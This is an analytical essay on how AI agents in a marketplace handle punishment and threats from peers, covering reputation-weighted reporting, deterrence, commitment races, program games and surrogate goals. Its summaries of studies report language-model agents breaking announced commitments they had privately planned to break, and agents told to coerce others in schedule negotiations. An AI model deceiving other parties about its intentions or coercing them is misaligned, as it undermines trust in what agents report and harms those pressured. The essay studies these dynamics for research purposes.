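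A dishonest agent can protect its RepVote score by mixing in accurate reports. With ten accurate and ten false reports, its reliability is 12/23, or about 0.52. EscRepVote replaces f with a growing penalty, counting the first false report as k, the second as 2k, the third as 3k and so on. If k is 3, ten false reports count as 165, and the same agent's reliability is 12/178, or about 0.07. If an agent has no accurate reports, its reliability falls from 2/3 to 1/3 after one false report and to 1/6 after two. Triggering a check would then take four agents with equally bad records.

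The table gives results for the agents trained on bad examples. The score measures how well each rule removed violators while sparing compliant agents. Removing agents at random would score 1.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
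| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Backfire did worse than chance among the chatbots. It removes a reporter after a single failed report, so it also expels honest agents that make a mistake. EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report; it only reduces the weight of that agent's later reports. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. At its best, scoring reporters this way caught the same share of violators as removing everyone reported, and wrongly removed compliant agents half as often.

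None of these rules gives any weight to whether the target would have yielded, and neither does the reporter's own calculation. Suppose a report succeeds with probability s, the target's absence is worth g to the reporter in each of the n rounds that remain, and filing the report costs p. Reporting then pays when

s × g × n > p

Under Roberts's condition, whether punishment benefits the punisher depends on the chance that the target yields. That chance plays no part here, so a commitment to refuse doesn't protect an agent from a peer that wants it removed. The platform can protect the agent by checking reports, which lowers s, and by penalising false ones, which raises p.

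An agent known to refuse might even be the first that its peers try to remove. In the marketplace example, each round of the purchasing agent's compliance is worth 4 to each peer. Suppose each peer also earns 3 a round by trading surplus stock with the agent. Removing the agent would stop the unwanted conduct but also end the trade, for a net gain of 1 a round. If the agent yields to pressure, a peer does better by slowing the agent's orders, since it gains 4 a round and keeps the trade. If the agent never yields, the peer gains nothing from pressure, and only removal leaves it better off.

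This is an inference from the payoffs. Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents with a reputation for refusing, and such a reputation may make no difference where any competitor's absence is valuable. The findings of Krasnow and colleagues fit this inference, because the students who didn't bargain with a bad partner were the most likely to stop cooperating.

Checking reports would help the purchasing agent only in some cases. If the agent undercuts the peers' price floor and the platform has no rule against that, a report should fail the check and damage the reporter's score. If the agent breaks the platform's rules by flooding the queue, the reports are accurate and the platform should remove it. The four peers can also all refuse to trade with the agent without filing a report, and then no one checks their reasons.

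### Warning others

Punishing an agent that never changes can also pay if other agents are watching. Cimpeanu and Han (2020), in *Making an Example*, model this with a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. The population contains three main types:

- Signalling punishers always cooperate. When a partner defects, they pay 1 to take 3 from it, and pay again to advertise that they have done so.
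- Stubborn defectors always defect.
- Fearful defectors cooperate with anyone who has advertised a punishment, and defect against everyone else.

Suppose that advertising also costs 1. A punisher that meets a stubborn defector then loses 3 in total, and the defector ends up with 2 − 3 = −1. The punisher gets nothing back from that defector, then or later. But it gets 1 from every fearful defector that has seen the signal. (In a very large population, the few encounters before the signal goes out hardly matter.) If 10 percent of the population are punishers, 10 percent are stubborn and 80 percent are fearful, the average payoffs are:

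- Punishers: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6
- Fearful defectors: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- Stubborn defectors: 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1

The punishers do best, even though punishing a stubborn defector never changes it. If all the defectors were stubborn, the punishers would have an average payoff of −2.6 and soon die out. Signalling helps punishers only by frightening onlookers. Against stubborn defectors alone, punishers that signal must make up more than 60 percent of the population to earn more than the defectors, while those that don't signal need only half. These payoffs imply that signalling is a disadvantage against stubborn defectors, although Cimpeanu and Han describe the change from a half to 60 percent as an advantage.

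Cimpeanu and Han also simulated populations of 100 agents that tend to copy whoever earns more, this time including unconditional cooperators. Without signalling, punishment raised cooperation only when the target lost more than three times as much payoff as the punisher. When signalling barely reduced the signaller's payoff, about half of the population cooperated even if punishers lost more than their targets, and about 70 percent cooperated once targets lost more than one and a half times as much as punishers. The model assumes that some defectors can recognise the signal and respond to it, and that punishers punish every stubborn defector they meet. A punisher that made one example and then left stubborn defectors alone might do even better, so an agent that refuses to yield could face a single public punishment instead of repeated punishment.

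Onlookers can also reward a punisher by trusting it more. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) uses language-model agents to reproduce an experiment in which people trusted those who had punished selfish behaviour. The agents punished selfishness 65 percent of the time when others could see their choice and 49 percent when nobody could. They behaved like the people in the original experiment only when given personas and explicitly prompted to think about their partners, so the result is weak evidence of how agents trading in a market would behave. Still, it suggests that an audience can increase punishment by AI agents too, although about three quarters of the punishment would happen without one.

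The effect on the deterrence argument is easy to see if onlookers are added to Roberts's condition. Let w be what the punisher gains from their reaction, and r again the chance that the target yields. Punishing then pays when

r × qb/c + w > p

If w is larger than p, a punisher benefits from punishing even when r is 0. In the marketplace, a peer loses 1 by slowing the purchasing agent's orders. If seeing this makes just one other agent comply for one round, the peer gains 4, for a net gain of 3, even if it knows that the purchasing agent will never yield.

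A public commitment may make this worse. The designer announces it so that peers will believe it, but every other agent in the market then also learns that someone is refusing. If the peers leave the refuser alone, others may learn that refusing works, so the peers have more reason to make an example of it than of an agent that refuses quietly. This too is an inference, since Cimpeanu and Han don't model announcements by defectors. The effect also depends on whether the onlookers can be pressured. If they have all made the same commitment, w is close to 0, and the peers gain as little from trying to frighten them as from punishing the target.

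## How a refusal to yield becomes believable

Peers that punish only to win compliance will leave the purchasing agent alone if they put its chance of yielding below about one in six. The designer can announce that the agent never yields, but this is weak evidence, because a designer whose agent would yield gains just as much from making the same claim. The peers also know that once one of them starts slowing the orders, the retailer loses less by complying than by refusing. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes threats work, argues that both sides of a threat want to look firm whatever their real policies are, so a rational observer should respond only to the strength of the evidence.

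### Removing the option to give in

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), later the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives the classic account of how to make such a claim believable. A buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house he values at $20,000. If he says he won't go higher, the seller has no reason to believe him, because he would rather pay $17,000 than lose the house. Suppose he then makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away. If the seller can verify the bet, the seller must choose between selling for $16,000 and not selling to him.

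The retailer could do something similar by leaving a deposit with a third party, which keeps the money if the agent ever complies after a sanction. Giving in to one peer saves the retailer 1 a round, so with 30 rounds left the deposit would have to exceed 30. If all four peers slow the orders, giving in saves 10 a round, and the deposit would have to exceed 300. Alternatively, the retailer could build the agent to be unable to change its prices in response to how its peers treat it.

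Schelling points out that the deposit has a weakness, because the peers can ask the third party to release the retailer. The third party gets nothing as long as the agent keeps refusing, so it should accept even a small payment to do so. Making the same bet with many people would help, because the peers would have to persuade all of them. Schelling also advises anyone who expects a threat to show their obstinacy before the other side has committed itself to carrying the threat out, since showing it afterwards does no good.

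Announcements by language-model agents are particularly weak evidence of what they will do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three models play six repeated games in which each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then acted. When agents broke their word, they had usually planned to. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk, so an announced refusal might deter one peer but not another. Agents also make promises they have no means of keeping, the subject of *Empty Commitments* (2026). For instance, an agent that keeps no memory between sessions can't track what it promised a peer last week.

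### Reading the agent's code

If other agents could read the program that controls an agent's behavior, they would not have to trust anyone's claim that it won't yield to punishment. The ideal case is a program game, where each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action, and each program receives the other's source code before acting.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player ordinarily does best by defecting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CliqueBot, a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player submits a different program instead, the other's CliqueBot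 defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither player wants to switch.

CliqueBot is fragile because it cooperates only with programs whose source code is identical to its own. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two agents relying on such a check will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A program called DupocBot avoids this by searching for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the length limit is high enough, two DupocBots will both find the proof and cooperate, even though each needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate.

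Other programs run the opponent's code to see what it does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes programs that avoid an endless chain of simulations by having a small chance of acting without simulating. If that chance is 5 percent, a chain has 20 links on average. This method works even on programs that are hard to interpret. A peer with a copy of the purchasing agent could simulate slowing the agent's orders and watch how it responds, without losing any business.

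Suppose the agent and one peer play a program game for a single round. The agent's program refuses every demand, and the peer's program slows the orders only if the agent would then comply. It wouldn't, so the peer's program does nothing and nobody loses. Neither side could do better with a different program. Now suppose the peer's program slows the orders of any agent that refuses, whatever its code, and the agent's program complies with any peer that is committed to doing this. The retailer loses 2 and the peer gains 4. Again, neither side could do better by switching, because the retailer would lose 3 if its agent refused.

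Reading code can make a threat credible as easily as a refusal. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) describes a general result that program games can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise finds no obvious winner between two agents that can simulate each other perfectly. It also mentions an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage when one agent predicts better than the other, because it can make commitments that the better predictor can verify.

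Real agents reveal much less than this. An LLM agent's behavior depends on its numerical weights as well as its instructions, and outsiders can often query a deployed model without seeing either. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities about what the other program is, instead of its code. These range from probabilities that identify the program exactly to probabilities that are the same whatever the program is, in which case the game becomes an ordinary one without shared code. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. If the purchasing agent were completely opaque, binding it would not benefit the retailer, because peers would slow its orders as readily as any other agent's and it couldn't cut the retailer's losses by complying.

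Peers can also misread the code they see. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested language models on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right up to 88 percent of the time, and the models did worse on programs that acted partly at random. Newer models would probably do better, but suppose a peer can tell refusers from yielders with 88 percent accuracy. If half of the agents in the market would yield, an agent that looks like a refuser has a 12 percent chance of yielding, which is low enough to deter the peer. If two-thirds would yield, the chance rises to 21 percent, and the peer gains on average by punishing.

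An agent's written instructions are easier to read, but the model may not follow them. The instructions can also reveal how to get past the refusal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes a prompt instructing an agent never to give in to "underwhelming" threats and always to give in to highly effective ones, so a peer that read it would learn to make a bigger threat.

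### Consulting its record

If peers can't read the agent, they may still be able to learn how it responded to earlier sanctions. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) models a large population in which getting this information reduces a player's payoff. Each challenger meets a random defender who owns something worth v. The challenger can try to take it or leave it alone, and the defender can yield or fight.

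| What happens | Challenger's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger leaves the defender alone | 0 | v |
| The challenger takes and the defender yields | v | 0 |
| The challenger takes and the defender fights | −c | −c |

The purchasing agent is in a similar position. The retailer does best when peers leave the agent alone and worst when they punish it and it refuses to yield. A peer gains if the agent yields and loses if it refuses. "Fighting" in the model therefore corresponds to refusing in the market, even though the agent doesn't retaliate.

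Before deciding whether to challenge a defender, a challenger can pay to learn whether the defender has a reputation for being tough or weak. In the simplest version, defenders become known as tough by fighting and weak by yielding, and they keep their current reputation when challengers leave them alone. A tough reputation tends to last because challengers who check it stay away, so the defender doesn't have to fight again to keep it. Even a defender that rarely fights can stay known as tough for a long time. A weak reputation attracts more challengers, so the defender has repeated chances to change it by fighting. A peer may therefore see a tough reputation that rests on a single refusal long ago.

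The price of information determines whether anyone looks. Suppose a share f of defenders always fight, the rest always yield, and reputations are accurate. A challenger's average payoffs are:

- Taking from everyone: (1 − f)v − fc
- Checking first, then taking only from the weak: (1 − f)v − a
- Leaving everyone alone: 0

Checking is therefore the best choice only when

a/c < f < 1 − a/v

If v and c are both 1 and a challenger gives up 0.2 to check, checking is worthwhile when between 20 and 80 percent of defenders fight. If the challenger gives up 0.4, the range narrows to between 40 and 60 percent, and from 0.5 upwards checking is never worthwhile. Without checking, challengers either take from everyone or leave everyone alone, depending on how common fighters are, so an individual defender gains nothing from a record of fighting.

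In Berger and De Silva's simulations, deterrence took hold when checking whether a defender would yield used few resources compared with fighting. Deterrence is never completely secure, because checking is not worthwhile once nearly every defender is tough, and defenders who would yield can spread unnoticed once nobody takes anything.

More detailed records made deterrence weaker. If challengers can see a long history, a defender only has to fight often enough to make taking unprofitable, which is v/(v + c) of the time. With v = 1 and c = 1.5, that is 40 percent. Defenders drift towards this figure until their records all look alike, and challengers stop checking them. Yielding then becomes common, and challengers go back to taking from everyone. Deterrence collapsed this way in one simulation where challengers saw the last 35 responses. An agent that always refuses wouldn't adjust how often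 it fights, but the designers of other agents might adjust theirs, and peers would then have less reason to check anyone's record.

A record is also only as reliable as the information entered in it. Schelling notes that people can stake their reputation on standing firm only if others can see both what they first insisted on and what they finally accepted. If the purchasing agent secretly complied with one peer's demand, the others would still see an unbroken series of refusals. The feedback scores in today's agent registries are also easy to inflate.

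### Testing it with a small punishment

A peer can also test the agent by slowing its orders slightly. Schelling recommends splitting a large threat into a series of small ones, because carrying out the first few makes the rest more believable. Carrying them out also lets the threatener see whether the target is weakening.

A test with a small sanction can easily mislead, because a sanction-sensitive agent also refuses when it would lose less from the sanction than from complying. Even a sanction that exceeds the loss from complying may not distinguish it from an agent that does not yield to punishment, because a sanction-sensitive agent that plans ahead may still refuse. The retailer loses 1 more by refusing once than by complying, but if its refusal convinces the peers to stop, it saves 2 in every later round.

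Language models add another difficulty because they can respond differently to the same situation. If each response is independent, an agent that yields one time in six has about a 4.5 percent chance of refusing 17 times in a row. A peer would therefore need to see 17 refusals in a row to be 95 percent confident that the agent yields less often than that. In 17 full-strength tests, the peer would lose 17 and the retailer 51, which is more than the retailer would lose in 25 rounds of compliance.

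### Do language models keep refusing when told to?

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether a language model keeps following an instruction to refuse while another agent repeatedly threatens it. The closest evidence on instructions comes from *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, one agent held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible, although it could give money away if it judged that reasonable. Another agent could ask repeatedly for money for a cause, over up to ten turns, but the rules forbade threats.

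Fifteen agents played 1,049 games in which one agent held money and another asked for it. The holder gave nothing in 47 percent of the games and everything in 11 percent. Under the same instructions, three models gave away less than 2 percent of the money on average, while others gave away a large share. The holder's model explained 47 percent of the variation in the amount given, while the asker's model explained 2 percent. Without the most extreme agents, these figures were 22 and 4 percent.

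Early responses predicted later ones well. The models that most often refused the opening request tended to lose the least overall. Holders whose first gift was $5 or less went on to give everything in 4 percent of games, compared with 80 percent when the first gift was between $25 and $50. A peer may therefore learn more from one test of an LLM agent than the calculation with independent responses implies.

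Threats may work differently from requests. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate schedules. Agents told to use coercion got their preferred slot in 53.5 percent of runs and reached no deal in 44.7 percent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although nobody had instructed them to refuse. Some models may therefore resist threats without any commitment, at least when they play national leaders. But these models escalated when threatened, which an unresponsive agent need not do.

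### The principal can rewrite the agent

Sadab and colleagues also found that further training can reverse how a model responds to pressure. They trained a small model on 8,000 conversations in which it always played the persuader. Nothing in the data encouraged it to give money away, but it saw almost no examples of refusal, and the share it gave away rose from 12 to 84 percent. When they trained another small model to imitate two models that never lost, its losses fell from 95 to 1 percent. A retailer that trained its agent to sell better could accidentally make it yield to pressure, while the agent's public record still showed years of refusals.

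The retailer may also change the agent on purpose to stop its losses, and even a small chance of a lasting change can make a delay worthwhile for a peer. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments include this kind of revision. Their agents rewrote their programs after seeing each round's payoffs, and could inspect only the program their opponent had used in the previous round. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that program games can also represent the principals who design agents. In that version, the peers have to predict how the retailer will respond to losses, which they can't learn from the agent's code.

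Peers can also pressure the retailer directly. Schelling observes that a party can protect itself from extortion by being unable to negotiate about the demand, but that this fails if the threatener can attach the threat to another negotiation. For example, a competitor that shares a warehouse with the retailer could bring up the price floor when they renew the lease.

Schelling's remedy is to give the negotiator instructions that are difficult to change, and to let the other side see this. For example, American officials can hold firm in trade talks when a law limits what they may concede and Congress won't meet in time to amend it. The retailer could lock its agent's settings for a fixed period, but the peers might then wait and slow the orders just before the lock expires. A lock would last longer if the retailer gave control of the settings to a firm that runs the same policy for many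 retailers. Schelling imagines institutions whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. If such a firm released one retailer from the policy, the peers of all its other clients would learn that pressure works.

A lock also prevents the retailer from correcting mistakes. If the agent starts flooding the queue without being asked to, the retailer will want to stop it quickly. It could lock only the agent's response to sanctions and keep control of everything else. But if the flooding stops soon after the peers slow the agent's orders, they can't tell whether the retailer fixed a fault or gave in, and they may use the same pressure to try to change the retailer's prices.

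## Standoffs between committed agents, and ways to soften them

Locking the purchasing agent's settings helps the retailer by deterring punishment, which works only if the peers are still free to stop punishing or not to start. But a competitor's designer can lock a peer's settings in the same way. For example, the designer could publish a program that slows any agent's orders for as long as that agent sells below the price floor, and then lock the program in place.

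Both designers would have the same reason to do this, because each side does best when the other adjusts, as in the program game between the agent and one peer. If neither adjusts, both lose. The table shows the payoffs for a single round, with the retailer's first and the peer's second. It assumes that the agent complies half the time when neither side has committed.

| | Peer adjusts | Peer always punishes refusal |
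|---|---|---|
| Agent adjusts | −1, 2 | −2, 4 |
| Agent never complies | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |

Suppose the designers choose whether to commit without seeing each other's choice, and neither can tell which of them will give way. Neither can gain by switching when the agent's designer commits with probability 2/3 and the peer's designer commits with probability 1/2. Both then commit one time in three, which leads to a standoff. On average, the retailer loses 1.5 and the peer gains about 0.67, so both do worse than if neither had been able to commit.

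### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how agents can end up rushing to commit themselves before others do. The problem arises among what he calls consequentialists, agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how they came to face their options. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating, and it will give in to a believable threat itself unless it worries enough about its reputation. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other has to swerve.

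Kokotajlo explains that whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it has learned about the others by then, and has little to do with clock time. Agents would do better as a group if they all learned more about the world and each other before committing. But each agent gains by committing while it still knows little, because the others will then have to adjust to it.

Agents that commit without knowing about each other may make commitments that clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies heavily, but define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the systems meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

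These two standards can prescribe very different divisions. Suppose the systems are dividing 100 units and the first can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, which is 33.3 for the first and 66.7 for the second. If each system insists on the standard that favours it, together they demand 116.7 units. In the marketplace, the peers' designers might sincerely regard undercutting as the offence, while the retailer's designer regards the price floor as extortion.

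Kokotajlo suspects AI systems could be more prone to this than people are, because a designer can install a lifelong commitment by altering code, and others may be able to verify it more easily. He describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and says he isn't certain the problem is big.

Standoffs can also begin without any commitment. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) models one player who claims resources and another who sees the claim only imperfectly and either accepts or contests it. Conflict sometimes occurs even though both know each other's preferences, and it becomes more likely as the responder's view of the claim gets noisier. If the players meet repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims when both see the same evidence of what was claimed, but deterrence may be impossible when only the responder sees it. A marketplace that published a single log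 of orders and delays might therefore prevent some standoffs.

### Whether rational agents would race at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on decision theory and AI safety, replied that commitment races happen only between agents that act foolishly when they meet an opponent who seems committed. Suppose two parties can divide $10 if they agree and get nothing if they don't, and one insists on $6. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. On average, the demander then gets slightly less than the $5 a fair demand would have brought. Committing earlier doesn't help, because the response depends only on the size of the demand.

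Yudkowsky later added that he was describing a property any solution would need, and had not derived one from first principles. Another participant in the discussion, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, did not know how to generalise the answer beyond that one game. Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably cope, but he was less confident about the AI systems people will actually build, which might pick up a cruder style of reasoning from game theory textbooks or from an early stage of their development.

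Kokotajlo suggested giving an agent a near-absolute rule against letting others exploit it. A critic answered that this works only against exploiters who back off when they see the rule. An exploiter can instead reason that compromising to avoid conflict will weaken its bargaining power, and adopt its own rule against compromising. Kokotajlo largely accepted this. An agent that never gives in to threats loses nothing through concessions, but others may still hurt it, and if enough of them do, the rule does more harm than good.

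Kokotajlo pointed out that bullying succeeds if most other agents give in, but leads to damaging fights if most of them resist. The marketplace payoffs are bad for the retailer because a peer that always punishes refusal gains 4 from an agent that complies and loses only 1 to an agent that doesn't. The peer therefore comes out ahead as long as fewer than 80 percent of the agents it meets are committed refusers.

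*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that agents need not rush to commit first. They can refuse to look at each other's commitments until they have made their own, and can take as long as they like. Their demands may still add up to more than is available, so the post proposes commitments that keep the loss small when the excess is small. Suppose each of two agents commits to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys enough of the other's share to bring it down to 49 percent, plus another half point for every point its own share falls below 51. Both finish with 47 percent, and 6 percent of the pie is lost.

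Without the second penalty, an agent could safely gamble that its opponent was timid. If it demanded 70 percent and the opponent turned out to be firm, it would still keep 49 percent. With the penalty, the loss is three times the overlap, so two agents that each demand 60 percent destroy 60 percent of the pie.

Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent following this plan could do even better by making an exception for opponents that had committed to an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. If agents make such exceptions, blind stubbornness becomes a winning strategy again, and agents again have a reason to race to commit first. The author still thinks the graduated penalties might keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

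### When refusing is worth the risk

The retailer therefore can't assume that the peers will stop. Let h be the chance that they punish a refusal even though they know the agent won't yield, L what that punishment costs the retailer, and c what complying would cost. In a single round, refusing is the cheaper policy when

h × L < c, or h < c/L

A commitment to refuse that makes sense against a single peer can be a mistake against a coordinated group. In the example, the retailer loses 2 by complying. If it refuses and one peer slows the orders, it loses 3, so refusing has the lower expected loss as long as the chance of punishment is below 2/3. If all four peers slow the orders, it loses 12, and the chance has to be below 1/6. These thresholds are simple arithmetic on the example's payoffs, not a published result.

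The condition assumes that the peers leave a complying agent alone. If they would sometimes punish it anyway, h should be how much refusing raises the chance of punishment. That increase is zero if the peer is a rival that slows the orders whatever the agent does, and may be large if the peer is angry or wants to warn others.

The thresholds hardly change when the game is longer. Suppose there are 30 rounds, uncommitted peers give up after one delay, and committed peers never give up. Refusing then loses less on average than complying if the chance that the peers are committed is below about 66 percent for one peer and 14 percent for four. But the possible losses grow with the number of rounds. Against four committed peers, the retailer would lose 360 by refusing throughout and 60 by complying.

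Yielding may also lead to further demands. Kokotajlo notes that even a purely consequentialist agent won't hand over its lunch money if it expects this to invite much more bullying. Suppose each time the agent gives in, there is a chance d of another demand that costs the retailer another 2. If the agent always gives in, the retailer loses c/(1 − d) in total on average. The table compares this with refusing the first demand and taking at most one round of punishment.

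| Chance of another demand after yielding | Average total cost of yielding | Refusing one peer is cheaper if h is below | Refusing all four is cheaper if h is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 4 | any value | 1/3 |
| 5/6 | 12 | any value | 1 |

If there is a 50% chance of a second demand, the agent should refuse a single peer even if that peer is certain to punish it. These figures make refusal look better than it is if the peers would keep punishing for many rounds. They also assume that the agent cannot change its mind after the first concession. A discussion of *the game theory of blackmail* suggests that a victim could pay in instalments, each of which buys one more period without harm. The purchasing agent already complies in this way, since it can go back to its old prices in any round. The retailer could also give in to one demand without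 accepting the next.

### Yielding some of the time

An agent can also yield at random, often enough to avoid most standoffs and rarely enough that threatening it doesn't pay. This is Yudkowsky's answer to the $6 demand, and it makes a bigger difference where a collision is very costly. Take a game of Chicken with these payoffs:

- Both drivers go straight: −100 each.
- One goes straight and the other swerves: 5 for the one who goes straight, −1 for the other.
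- Both swerve: 0 each.

A fair arrangement would be to toss a coin for who goes straight, which is worth 2 to each driver on average. If one driver instead commits to going straight and the other swerves 97 percent of the time, the committed driver averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is worse than the coin toss. The other driver averages −3.97, compared with −1 for always swerving and −100 for never swerving. The other driver therefore gives up about 3 on average, compared with always swerving, to make the commitment unprofitable.

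In general, the target should yield with a probability just below

(threatener's fair payoff + its loss if the target refuses) / (its gain if the target yields + its loss if the target refuses)

In the game of Chicken this is 102/105, or about 97.1 percent.

By the same formula, random yielding helps the purchasing agent much less. Suppose a peer threatens to slow the orders and does so only if the agent refuses. The peer gains 4 from compliance, loses 1 from carrying out the threat and is owed nothing, so the agent can comply at most one time in five. (The earlier threshold of one in six was for a peer that slows the orders first and hopes for more than one round of compliance.) If all four peers are committed, yielding one time in five reduces the retailer's average loss from 12 to 10. The reduction is small because punishing does the peer little harm, and it would be much larger if a standoff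 were disastrous for the threatener.

For the queue demand, by contrast, if the agent owes its peers a clear queue, their fair payoff is 4, so the formula's fraction becomes 5/5 and the agent can comply every time. The agent therefore has to judge correctly what it owes in order to yield at the right rate.

The target also has to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. Suppose the four peers secretly share their gains and have only one of them do the punishing. Compliance is then worth 16 to the group and punishment costs it 1, so the safe rate of yielding falls from one in five to one in 17. An agent that still yields one time in five would be worth threatening. If the target doesn't know the threatener's payoffs at all, supporters of the method recommend that it refuse outright. The threatener has to know the policy in advance, because otherwise the policy can't deter threats.

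Repeated offers cause a further problem. Suppose a proposer demands $9 of the $10 and the responder accepts with a probability just below 5/9. If the proposer can offer an even split after a refusal, it averages about $7.20. The responder therefore has to treat later offers as part of the same bargain and reject some of those too, so it may lose good deals with partners who had an honest reason to come back with a better offer.

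### Dividing gains so that threats count for less

Random yielding depends on some standard of fairness, and under some standards a player can raise its fair share simply by acquiring a way to hurt the other. ROSE values are a rule for dividing gains that is meant to prevent this, for players that can pay each other. The rule considers each player in turn as the first mover, while the other just makes its best reply. The first mover's extractable surplus is the best total the two could reach after its move, minus what the other could get by replying selfishly. Each player receives

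½ × best total + ½ × (own extractable surplus − the other's)

For the purchasing agent and one peer, the highest total payoff is 2, reached when the agent complies and the peer leaves its orders alone. The peer's extractable surplus is 2, because it gains 4 from compliance and could pay the retailer 2 for it. The agent's extractable surplus is 0. The rule therefore gives 2 to the peer and 0 to the retailer, so the agent complies and the peer compensates the retailer in full. The peer's ability to slow the orders does not affect the result.

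The rule still fails against conditional threats, according to its author. Suppose the peer can commit to slowing the orders only if the agent refuses. The agent's best selfish reply is now to comply and lose 2, so the peer's extractable surplus rises to 4. The retailer's payoff drops to −1, because the peer has to pay it only 1 for complying. The damage has a limit, so a delay that cost the retailer 12 instead of 3 would give the same result. The author writes that threats are profitable only "in proportion to what you're getting out of them".

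When players can't pay each other, the rule can also allow several outcomes in the same game, and the players then have to bargain over which to use. The rule counts only the players' own gains, not the losses of customers who would pay more under the price floor, so two agents could follow it and still settle on something close to a cartel.

### Giving threats a harmless target

Surrogate goals reduce the harm done when a threat is carried out, without changing the threat's influence. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob has told his AI agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertising. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost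 to her and with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the agents' instructions that leaves no principal worse off than under the original instructions, however the bargaining turns out. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives a reason to prepare such changes, which is that early general-purpose AI systems might make incompatible demands in high-stakes negotiations, since they could be capable in other ways without being skilled at bargaining.

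Bob's arrangement takes nothing away from Alice, so she has no reason to rush to commit first, as she might if he were committing never to give in. But she is indifferent between the two threats and may still choose the advertising. Bob could give her a reason to prefer the surrogate threat by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats, although the agent would then also respond differently to people who ignore the surrogate goal. The arrangement also depends on Alice believing that the agent treats the two threats alike.

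The paper tests whether language models can do this. GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner that it will spread damaging rumours unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. There is also a version of each scenario with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore. The researchers compared four methods:

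- Instructions that explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, so that the model answers surrogate threats as it would answer real ones.
- A three-step procedure, in which one prompt asks whether the text contains a surrogate threat, another has the model rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and another asks for a response to the rewritten text.
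- The same procedure with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

The three-step procedure runs each prompt in a fresh context, so the model that gives the final response sees only an ordinary threat. It can't reason that it can ignore the threat because burning money is harmless.

The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the model gave in to surrogate threats with how often it had originally given in to real ones. Fine-tuning matched the original rate most closely, the three-step procedure did nearly as well, and simple instructions did much worse.

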